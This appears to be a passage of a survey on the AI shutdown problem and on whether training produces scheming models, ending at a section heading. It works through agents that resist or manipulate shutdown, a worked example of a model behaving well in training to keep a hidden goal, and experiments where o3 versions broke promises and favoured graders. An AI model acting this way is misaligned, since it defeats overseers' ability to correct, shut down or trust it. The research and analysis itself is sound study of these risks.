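Researchers have stated the problem of shutting down an AI system in at least four mathematical forms, which makes it a good case for separating difficulties in the problem itself from difficulties that come from the mathematics. Stuart Russell illustrates the basic worry with a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so if it is capable enough to see this, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

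### A button for an agent with a known goal

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, treated the problem as one of choosing a utility function. They called an agent corrigible if it cooperated with what its creators regarded as corrections. Shutdown is the crudest correction, so they used it as a small test case, without expecting anyone to fit real systems with a shutdown button.

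In the model, the agent acts, people either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its designers have a function U_N, which rewards normal work but may contain mistakes, and a function U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a single function that meets five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it. Any successors or subsystems it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue U_N.

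The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and the chance of a press is one half. Leaving the button alone is then worth 6 on average, while disabling it is worth 9 after a penalty of 1, so the agent disables it. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent does best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defend building an agent that prefers shutdown, partly because an AI system that escaped human control would then switch itself off. They consider manipulation a less serious risk than Soares and colleagues did.

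Stuart Armstrong had suggested making the two cases equally attractive. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone guarding an AI system with a finger on a detonator, and asked what would happen if the system did not care about the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

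f(a) = E(U_N given no press, after action a) − E(U_S given a press, after action a)

and E stands for the expected value. In the example f is 10 − 2 = 8, so being shut down is also worth 10 and the agent gains nothing by influencing the button. The correction has to change with the agent's situation. Otherwise an agent that won the lottery would suddenly have more to lose from shutdown.

This agent shuts down when someone presses the button, but it fails the requirement about subsystems. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. Adding an emergency stop would lower the utility from normal work by 0.01, and leaving it out would cause an accident with a utility of −1,000 if anyone pressed the button. The agent leaves it out because the accident lowers the second term of f by 1,000, which raises f by 1,000 and exactly cancels the loss, so only the 0.01 affects its choice.

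The agent can also acquire an incentive to press its own shutdown button. Suppose a coin toss will give it a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it does nothing, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm to raise its expected utility from 5 to 10.

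Soares and colleagues proved that, until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will. Both failures follow from this. They thought a different way of reasoning about an action's effects might fix the failure with the coin, because it resembles the evidential reasoning that goes wrong in the smoking lesion problem. The failure with the machinery looked harder to fix. Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids it, but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

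It is also unclear what to ask for instead. An agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might use huge resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues concluded that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximisation, though they didn't know what could replace it.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) keeps utility maximisation and instead drops the assumption that the agent knows its goal. A robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can take an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

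Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which value is correct, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot leaves its off switch working because it expects to benefit from what she knows.

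That result requires the robot to treat the person's decision as evidence about the action's value. If it treated the button press as a random event, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of −2 for acting and 0 for switching off, so waiting could never beat switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this case resembles the indifference results of Soares and colleagues. The agent in *Corrigibility* learns nothing about its goal from the button because the formalism leaves it no uncertainty about that goal.

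The benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and even a small chance that the person will make a mistake makes acting better. In the original example, the robot would still wait for a person who chose wrongly up to about 43% of the time. If it were 99% sure of the +10, it would stop waiting once her error rate passed about 2%. This can be reasonable. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

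This result is less reassuring for a system that studies people for years. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal in their model. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it wants to know, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a related objection the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned all it can about human preferences, a person's wish to switch it off gives it no new information, so it has no reason to defer. This does little harm if the agent has learned the right preferences, but it may be confidently mistaken if it started with the wrong set of possibilities.

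Soares and colleagues had made this second point in 2015. If designers told an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and left it to find out what satisfies them, the agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. It would be uncertain about what satisfies people but not about the goal of maximising satisfaction, which the designers got wrong. Making the agent more uncertain doesn't solve this, and it makes the agent less useful, because it then underrates its own knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions available.

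The problem is more complicated still when the person doesn't know everything relevant. Suppose the robot has found out that its action is worth +10, but the person knows only the original odds, which give the action an expected value of −2. She would switch the robot off, so it serves her better by acting without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses cases in which each side has private information. Giving either side more of this information can make the AI system wait more or less often, even under otherwise ideal assumptions.

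### Interruptions during learning

Neither model includes a training process. A reinforcement learning agent could learn to avoid shutdown without any plan to survive, because interruptions lowered its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

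Whether it learns this depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the estimate towards a target made of the reward just received, r, and the estimated value of the next state, s′, which a factor γ discounts:

Q-learning: r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

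Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's choice of action. Q-learning ignores the override because it updates its value estimates using the best available next action. Sarsa updates using the action the override forced, so it learns lower values for states where people interrupt it.

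In one example, a routine gives a reward of 1 per step but passes through a state where interruptions happen, while another gives 0.9 per step and avoids that state. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the first routine is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, if nobody interrupts it, and the second is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the first is worth less than 1.75. A Sarsa agent therefore learns to take the second routine, while a Q-learning agent still takes the first. A small change to Sarsa fixes this: when someone overrides the agent, the update uses an action the agent would have chosen itself.

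Orseau and Armstrong proved that an agent trained with Q-learning, or with a corrected version of Sarsa, comes to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, so interruptions can't be certain from the start, and the guarantee holds only in the long run. They proved a similar result for an uncomputable agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. The result doesn't cover AIXI, which explores too little. MIRI (2016), in *New paper safely interruptible agents*, called the work a new angle of attack on corrigibility.

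The new mathematics replaced the question of what an agent should want with a question about a term in an update rule, which programmers can change quickly. It also left out much of the original worry, because the theorem concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted. A system could instead infer from general knowledge of the world that someone is about to switch it off. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether their result extended to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating values. Developers now mostly use such methods to train language models.

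### Preferences with gaps

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley drops an assumption that the other approaches had mostly kept. He calls his method constructive decision theory, which means using the simple formal conditions of decision theory to design and train agents. In 2024 he had proved a general version of the shutdown problem, showing that under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get if nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably try to prevent the press.

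According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), this theorem and the earlier ones all assume complete preferences. Given any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Any small bonus to one option breaks exact indifference, which is why Armstrong's method needs a correction that changes with every event. But someone torn between careers in law and music is usually still torn if the law firm adds $100 to the salary. That person's preferences are incomplete, with a gap between the two careers.

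Thornley proposes training agents to have gaps of this kind about when they shut down. The agent should have preferences only between courses of action that end at the same time. In practice, lacking a preference means choosing at random. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent will never accept worse results at every possible shutdown time just to make a later shutdown more likely.

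Suppose an agent is summarising a legal case. It has a 65% chance of being shut down early, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, when it would score 9, so its expected score is 5.1. It could cut the chance of early shutdown to 25% by spending time writing a script to manage its own running. The two scores would then fall to 1 and 7, but the expected score would rise to 5.5. An ordinary maximiser would write the script, while Thornley's agent wouldn't, because its work would score lower whether shutdown came early or late.

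To produce such agents, the researchers make them repeat a task many times without any memory of previous attempts, and lower the reward for choosing the same length too often. On attempt i, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, c is its score and m is the best possible score for that length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long version on its first two attempts has its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it does so again and by about 1.11 if it switches. Since it can't remember what it did, its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible.

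*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) first tested this on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural network agents and tested them on grids they had not seen in training. These agents chose fairly randomly between lengths, and for a given length they collected a larger share of the available coins than agents trained with an ordinary reward, possibly because the randomness reduced overfitting.

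The results for language models are weaker. In October 2026 the researchers found that their earlier figures were partly due to the order of the answer options, and reran the experiments. In the corrected version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, four models learned to vary their choice of length on the kind of question they were trained on. On new questions like the one about the legal case, they paid to delay shutdown 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models with ordinary training, but still did so in 66% to 93% of their answers. When the gain from paying was small, they paid 17 to 27 points less often. Answers to hypothetical questions are only indirect evidence of what a system would do if it could really influence its shutdown.

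Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents sacrifice too much for safety. In a grid where pressing a button gives the agent more time, the trained agent presses it about half the time, no matter how many extra coins it could collect. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness, which compares an agent only with others that run for equally long, differs from the everyday notion. Thornley replies that in the real world an agent is rarely certain when it will be shut down. Under that uncertainty, it would behave like someone who can't affect the date of their death but still makes sensible plans.

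Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's 2024 theorem shows much about requests. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. An agent could prefer to keep working but prefer to stop if asked, either because the request is evidence of danger, as in the off-switch game, or because it cares about respecting requests. This is a fair description of a well-trained agent, but Thornley intends his proposal as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals, and designers can't count on those agents to care about requests.

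### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

*A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* stresses that the 2015 results follow straightforwardly from expected utility maximisation and need no unusual ideas about agents. The results therefore apply to future AI systems only if those systems behave as if they maximise expected utility. Early alignment researchers often argued that capable systems would do so, because any other behaviour leads to avoidable losses.

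Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can sell it C, then B, then A again. The agent is now three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the process. This is called a money pump. To avoid it, the agent must have transitive preferences, meaning preferences that don't go round in a circle.

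In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if maximising expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions. The preferences must be complete and transitive. They must be continuous, which roughly means that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough. They must also be independent, meaning that mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Philosophers and economists have devised money-pump arguments against violating each condition, and alignment researchers often call the combined argument the coherence theorems.

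Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the conclusion rules out almost nothing. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if its utility function gives 1 to histories in which it twitches on schedule and 0 to all others. One can write a similar function for a robot that always shuts down when asked. To predict that an agent will resist shutdown, one also has to assume that it cares about something like coffee or diamonds and not about how it behaves along the way. Katja Grace replied in 2021 that coherence arguments still describe a force, since an agent that cares about anything and notices that its inconsistencies get it less of what it wants has a reason to remove them. This seems right, but a robot that consistently obeys its off switch has no inconsistencies for the force to act on.

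Thornley's objection, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), concerns completeness. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses, so the argument depends on money pumps, and an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the one meant for it. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A+, it would then refuse A and keep B.

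In their reply, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a veto. The members could often all expect to do better by agreeing in advance to accept some trades that one of them would otherwise block. An agent that could make such agreements would tend to complete its preferences. If they are right, Thornley's agents might lose their neutrality as they became more capable, unless training also gave them a reason not to make these agreements.

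Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), go further and deny that rationality requires completeness. They argue that people hold values they can't measure on one scale, and that no agent with limited computing power can maximise expected utility over everything it cares about. They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those for a good assistant, instead of with a utility function. On this view, stopping when asked could be part of the role. Researchers then don't have to assign a utility to shutdown, but they have less to prove mathematically, and whether a system has learned its role becomes a question about training.

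Nobody has shown that capable agents must have complete preferences, but ordinary training may well produce such preferences. The four language models in Cullen and colleagues' corrected experiments already chose one shutdown time fairly consistently on most questions before the special training. In other tests, some language models have kept working when told that continuing would lead to their shutdown, but Thorstad reports that clearer instructions reduced or removed this behaviour.

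### Difficulties that remain when the mathematics changes

The coin-and-arm failure comes from the formalism, specifically from calculating an action's value on the condition that nobody presses the button. The off-switch game has no equivalent failure. Agents with incomplete preferences don't need an exactly balanced correction, and the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa matters only for agents that learn by those methods.

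The problem with the heavy machinery, however, recurs in other formalisms. Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. They note that this is wrong for planned interruptions, since an agent that people stop at 2am every night should leave its work in a safe state beforehand. They suspect that this needs a completely different solution. Thornley's condition has a similar gap. A reply to a question about *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that the condition guarantees nothing about subagents, which the agent would create if doing so looked useful at every possible shutdown time. It adds that exact copies would inherit the agent's neutrality, and that the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was building.

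In all three cases, researchers removed the agent's motive to resist shutdown by making it ignore its own influence over whether shutdown happens. Such an agent also has little reason to keep the switch working. The robot in the off-switch game does have a reason, because it values what the person knows, but that reason weakens as the robot learns. This difficulty seems to be part of the problem itself, since the agent has to care whether people can stop it without caring whether they do. Another such difficulty is deciding what counts as shutting down. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped immediately, and choosing a utility function or learning algorithm doesn't settle how long the agent should have to finish safely.

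*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know. So researchers don't have to choose between making the agent uncertain about the goal and leaving gaps in its preferences. The mathematics of ideal agents doesn't cover whether training can reliably produce either property.

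Armstrong's work suggests that a change of mathematics need not change which problem a researcher cares about. He proposed utility indifference in 2010, helped write *Corrigibility* in 2015 and turned to reinforcement learning a year later, with the same aim throughout. The history of incomplete preferences is better evidence that the mathematics researchers use can lead them to overlook a solution. Robert Aumann published a utility theory without completeness in 1962, and Soares and colleagues were openly looking for an alternative to utility maximisation in 2015. Yet Thornley, who came from decision theory, did not propose incomplete preferences as a solution to the shutdown problem until 2024. His idea did not depend on any new AI system. Researchers who accepted the coherence argument did have a reason to pass over the idea, since they expected capable agents to have complete preferences,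 but that expectation itself came from the mathematics.

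## One question under three measures: is a trained model likely to scheme?

An agent that wants to keep its goal could do what its trainers want for as long as they can change it, then pursue its own goal afterwards. Estimates of how likely training is to produce such a schemer vary widely. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the chance at about 25% for a system that is somewhat more capable than people, has coherent goals and understands its own situation. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put it at perhaps 0.1% or less for future AI systems in general. Much of the disagreement is about how to count the models that training might have produced.

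### Networks with goals of their own

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the danger its modern description. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for good parameters. If the network it finds also works by searching, that network is a learned optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser.

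Programmers write the objective that gradient descent uses, but they don't write the objective the network learns. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach doors or red things, and the two goals lead to different behaviour only once the doors are blue. Langosco and colleagues later demonstrated this kind of goal misgeneralisation using coins instead of doors.

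A learned optimiser that understands its situation might hide the difference between its own goal and the one training rewards. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, a robot crosses a small grid five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change that goal after each of the first two runs, but not later. If the robot goes to B immediately, training replaces its goal with A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. The robot therefore achieves its own goal more often if it behaves well during training.

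Hubinger and colleagues argued that a network will scheme only if its objective covers what happens after training has changed its parameters, it represents at least roughly what training selects for, and it predicts that the threat of being changed will end. They also gave an early version of the counting argument, which holds that when many objectives fit the training data equally well, most networks that do well in training will be misaligned, because there is a misaligned network for each wrong objective.

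### Carlsmith's counting argument

Carlsmith applied this reasoning to scheming. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. To score well without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal. It must want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, provided it wants them over the long run and sees that doing well in training will help it get them. So "more" schemers than non-schemers do well in training, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

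Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to pick any of the models. People can build cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, because they don't choose the arrangement at random. He imagines that there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps would cancel that advantage, which is a small number given that training a very large model may take more than a million.

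Carlsmith is persuaded by the version he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well, so without a good reason to think training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is some reason to guess Chinese, but Bob's taste could easily matter more than the number of restaurants. Carlsmith admits the argument is "unprincipled and informal".

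He also points out that "count" is a loose word here, because the set of possible goals seems to be infinite. The argument therefore needs a measure, a rule for how much weight each goal gets.

### One intended goal and a hundred others

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the measure. Suppose training could end in any of 101 solutions, all of which earn full reward. One pursues the intended goal, and the other 100 scheme. Each scheming solution needs a program 10 bits longer than the intended one, and the intended solution takes up 50 times as much of parameter space as each scheming one.

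| Measure | Weight of the intended solution | Weight of each scheming solution | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| Program length | 1 | 1/1,024 | 9% |
| Parameter volume | 50 | 1 | 67% |

Weighting by program length uses Solomonoff's rule, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit. The 100 schemers have a combined weight of 100/1,024, or about 0.098, compared with 1 for the intended solution. Weighting by volume gives the schemers 100 out of a total of 150, or two-thirds.

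All three rows describe the same 101 solutions. The second and third rows also depend on whether the invented differences favor the schemers. If the scheming programs were 10 bits shorter instead of longer, weighting by length would make a schemer more than 99.99% likely. Hubinger and colleagues expected something closer to this, reasoning that misaligned objectives are so numerous that several will usually be simpler than the intended one.

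Weighting by length is a kind of equal counting. A 100-bit program stored in a 1,000-bit file leaves the other 900 bits free, so 2^900 of the possible files contain it. A 110-bit program appears in only 2^890, which is 1,024 times fewer. In the example, counting behaviours equally gives 99%, and counting files equally gives 9%. Weighting by volume likewise amounts to counting parameter settings, because a real computer can store only a finite number of them.

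Belrose and Pope suspect that the whole worry about scheming grew out of Christiano's argument that the Solomonoff prior is malign. If they were right, this would be a clear case of an idealisation creating a research problem, but the evidence is weak. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a different scenario of Christiano's, in which systems produced by future machine learning control important infrastructure and turn on people all at once. Carlsmith mentions the malign prior but doubts that arguments about unlimited searches through programs deserve much weight, if any.

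### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope object that, by the same kind of counting, neural networks should never generalise. They describe a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network was trained on only 992 problems. A function that gets those 992 right can give any answer to the rest, so one picked at random from all such functions would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 tries. Yet networks trained on this task learn to solve new problems. Counting functions also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can represent more bad functions, but they usually generalise better.

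Networks can represent bad solutions, which fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks on one set of examples while rewarding them for failing on another. These networks classified nearly all their training examples correctly but got less than 53% of new ones right, where guessing would give 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way got 98.5% of new examples right, even though many of the bad solutions were close to the path that training took.

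Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule's answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Someone who applied it to every angle at which a die might come to rest would expect the die to end up balanced on a corner quite often. They think the hazy counting argument relies on the same rule, applied to a poorly defined set of "ways" that training could go. They add that many researchers once found a similar hazy argument that models would overfit appealing, and its conclusion was false.

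Steven Byrnes replied in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A simple program leaves more bits of a file free, so more files contain it. The rule for addition is short, while a table of arbitrary answers to 100 million problems is extremely long, so someone who counts programs should expect a network to learn addition. Evan Hubinger made a similar point. This seems to be a good reply to the overfitting example, which refutes anyone who counts functions equally, but not someone who counts programs. However, the reply doesn't show that schemers have short programs.

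Another commenter brought up CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels was enough to make the agent pursue it, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels. Byrnes answered that scheming is different because a schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is. More varied data can rule out an agent that just likes running to the right, but a schemer will work out what each new level requires. He conceded that the CoinRun agents were nowhere near capable of this, and that counting arguments provide negligible evidence about systems that can't scheme.

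### How simple is a schemer?

If we should count programs, the argument depends on whether schemers are simpler than other models. Carlsmith tried to estimate the difference. Any capable model has to represent honesty, reward and many other concepts to understand the world, so giving it a goal requires only a way to point at a concept it already has. If it has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with a very simple goal would save about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

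Carlsmith concludes that this advantage is probably tiny. A schemer also has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking whether it is safe to stop, and he guesses that the burden of this extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Fifty bits is a negligible share of a network's capacity, but if we weight models by program length, as Solomonoff's prior does, being 50 bits shorter makes a model 2^50 (about a million billion) times more likely. Which comparison is more realistic depends on how strongly gradient descent favours simple solutions, which neither calculation measures.

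Belrose and Pope think the known biases of training make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that nobody can stop it. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty. But he points out that arguments about powerful AI usually assume a system that can plan far ahead and deceive people, so training must already have overcome most of the bias against those abilities.

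They also doubt that a search inside a network gives the whole system a goal. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that with more searching, the program would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than start plotting to blackmail the hospital. The example is a fair warning against reading too much into an internal score, but its classifier has learned only from past medical plans. A model that evaluates plans using broad knowledge of the world might choose very different ones.

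### Does training follow volume?

The case for weighting solutions by parameter volume depends on whether gradient descent selects solutions much as random sampling would, which researchers can test. If someone drew parameter settings at random until one fit the training data, the chance of ending up with a given solution would be proportional to its volume. If gradient descent gives similar results, volume is the right measure for trained networks, or close to it.

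*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) reports that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual kind of gradient descent, behaves roughly like a Bayesian sampler. The experiments compared how often SGD and random sampling arrived at a particular function, and the two frequencies matched well for standard networks. The paper concludes that a network's bias toward simple functions comes mostly from the way parameters map to functions, rather than from gradient descent.

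*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two later tests with opposite results. Peleg and Hein drew random settings until they found networks that fitted up to 32 training examples. These networks generalised worse than ones trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and estimated the volumes with methods from molecular simulation. In many of their models, most of the volume belonged to solutions that generalised about as well as those gradient descent finds, or better.

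Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. Random guessing is impractical with more than a few training examples, so they used an algorithm that physicists developed for counting the states of a material. Each of their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, all equal to 1 or −1. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and records the network's accuracy on training and test images. Each visit to a pair of accuracies adds a penalty that makes the algorithm less likely to return to that pair. Eventually it visits all the pairs about equally often, and the accumulated penalties show how many networks have each pair. They tested 30, 300 and 600 training images, and the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the number of images grew.

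The shape of the network also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified network that multiplies matrices together. They proved that as its layers get wider, random guessing eventually does no better on new data than ignoring the training data, but as the number of layers grows, it eventually generalises perfectly. In their experiments, gradient descent did well in both cases. Large language models are both wide and deep, so it is unclear what these theorems imply for them.

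Volume and program length are also more closely related than the invented example suggests. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which Belrose co-wrote, relates the volume around a trained network to the number of bits needed to describe it. If the distribution of random starting parameters determines the code, a region with 50 times the volume needs about 5.6 fewer bits. Singular learning theory connects simplicity to volume in a similar way. But if "simple" just means "large in volume", one can't use an intuitive sense of simplicity to work out which solutions are large. Carlsmith warns against this kind of circularity, as do Belrose and Pope.

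None of these experiments compares schemers with other models. They mostly use small networks that classify images or reconstruct matrices, so the factor of 50 in the invented example does not correspond to any measurement. To measure it, researchers would first need a way to recognise a scheming solution when they sampled one. The dispute continues, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) still treats the basic inference, that the result is probably an X because there are many more Xs than Ys, as worth setting out.

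The mathematics has probably shaped how people argue about scheming more than what they conclude. Hubinger and Byrnes think in terms of program length because of algorithmic information theory, the field that grew out of Solomonoff's work. But program length can suggest that scheming is likely or unlikely, depending on whether schemers are shorter or longer programs than non-schemers. Carlsmith considered several kinds of simplicity but relied mainly on an argument that uses none of them.

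### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Researchers can avoid choosing a measure by experimenting on trained models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Axel Højmark and colleagues asked whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes will earn reward from its grader, the program that scores its work. Normally the two are the same, so they planted false beliefs in the model that made the two differ.

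Simply telling the model about the grader's preferences might not work, since a capable model could disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. Instead, they trained the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For example, one copy of a model learned that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's programs that mostly use double quotation marks, the measurement is

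gap = R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double)

A positive gap means the model favors its grader's preference. If the two rates were 70% and 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points. The main results use a logarithmic version, which works better when a rate is near 0% or 100%. The documents have to describe two opposed preferences because models that learned only one party's preference tended to act as if the others shared it.

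Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right target, but on three of four tests it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They think this version had not learned its preference thoroughly. That is plausible, but it also means that a small gap is hard to interpret.

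They then made 36 altered copies of each of the four versions of OpenAI's o3, none of which had had safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gaps changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU law. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing documents. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

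In the most striking result, the model's honesty depended on what it had learned the grader rewards. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second task, which tempts the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

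The researchers also tested models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. In another, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

Højmark and colleagues also cite findings about the internals of other models. Anthropic found activity associated with graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the model was using that representation.

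One of Hubinger and colleagues' three conditions is that a model has some idea of what training selects for. These findings show that at least some models meet this condition, and that during the o3 run this idea increasingly influenced the model's behavior. Counting possible goals could not have shown this, because a count gives no reason to expect early and late versions of a model to differ. The trend comes from a single training run, though, so it may not hold for others.

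Højmark and colleagues' method does not test the other two conditions. A model may want its grader's approval as an end in itself, or it may want approval so that nobody changes some other goal it has. Carlsmith counts only models of the second kind as schemers, and only if they are seeking power. The method can't distinguish the two kinds, since both follow the grader.

A variation on the method might distinguish a schemer from a model that values approval for its own sake. Researchers could teach a model, through documents, that a grader will keep scoring its work but that nobody will use the scores to train, restrict or replace it. A model that values approval should still try to please the grader, while a schemer would have much less reason to. But a schemer might suspect that the documents were false, which would give it a reason to keep behaving well.

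## What paper counts and headcounts show

Agent foundations made up more than a sixth of the AI safety papers at major conferences in 2020 and less than a hundredth in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers hardly changed, but their share fell because almost everything else in the field grew. Theorists had also never sent most of their work to these conferences, so the counts leave it out.

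### Six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025

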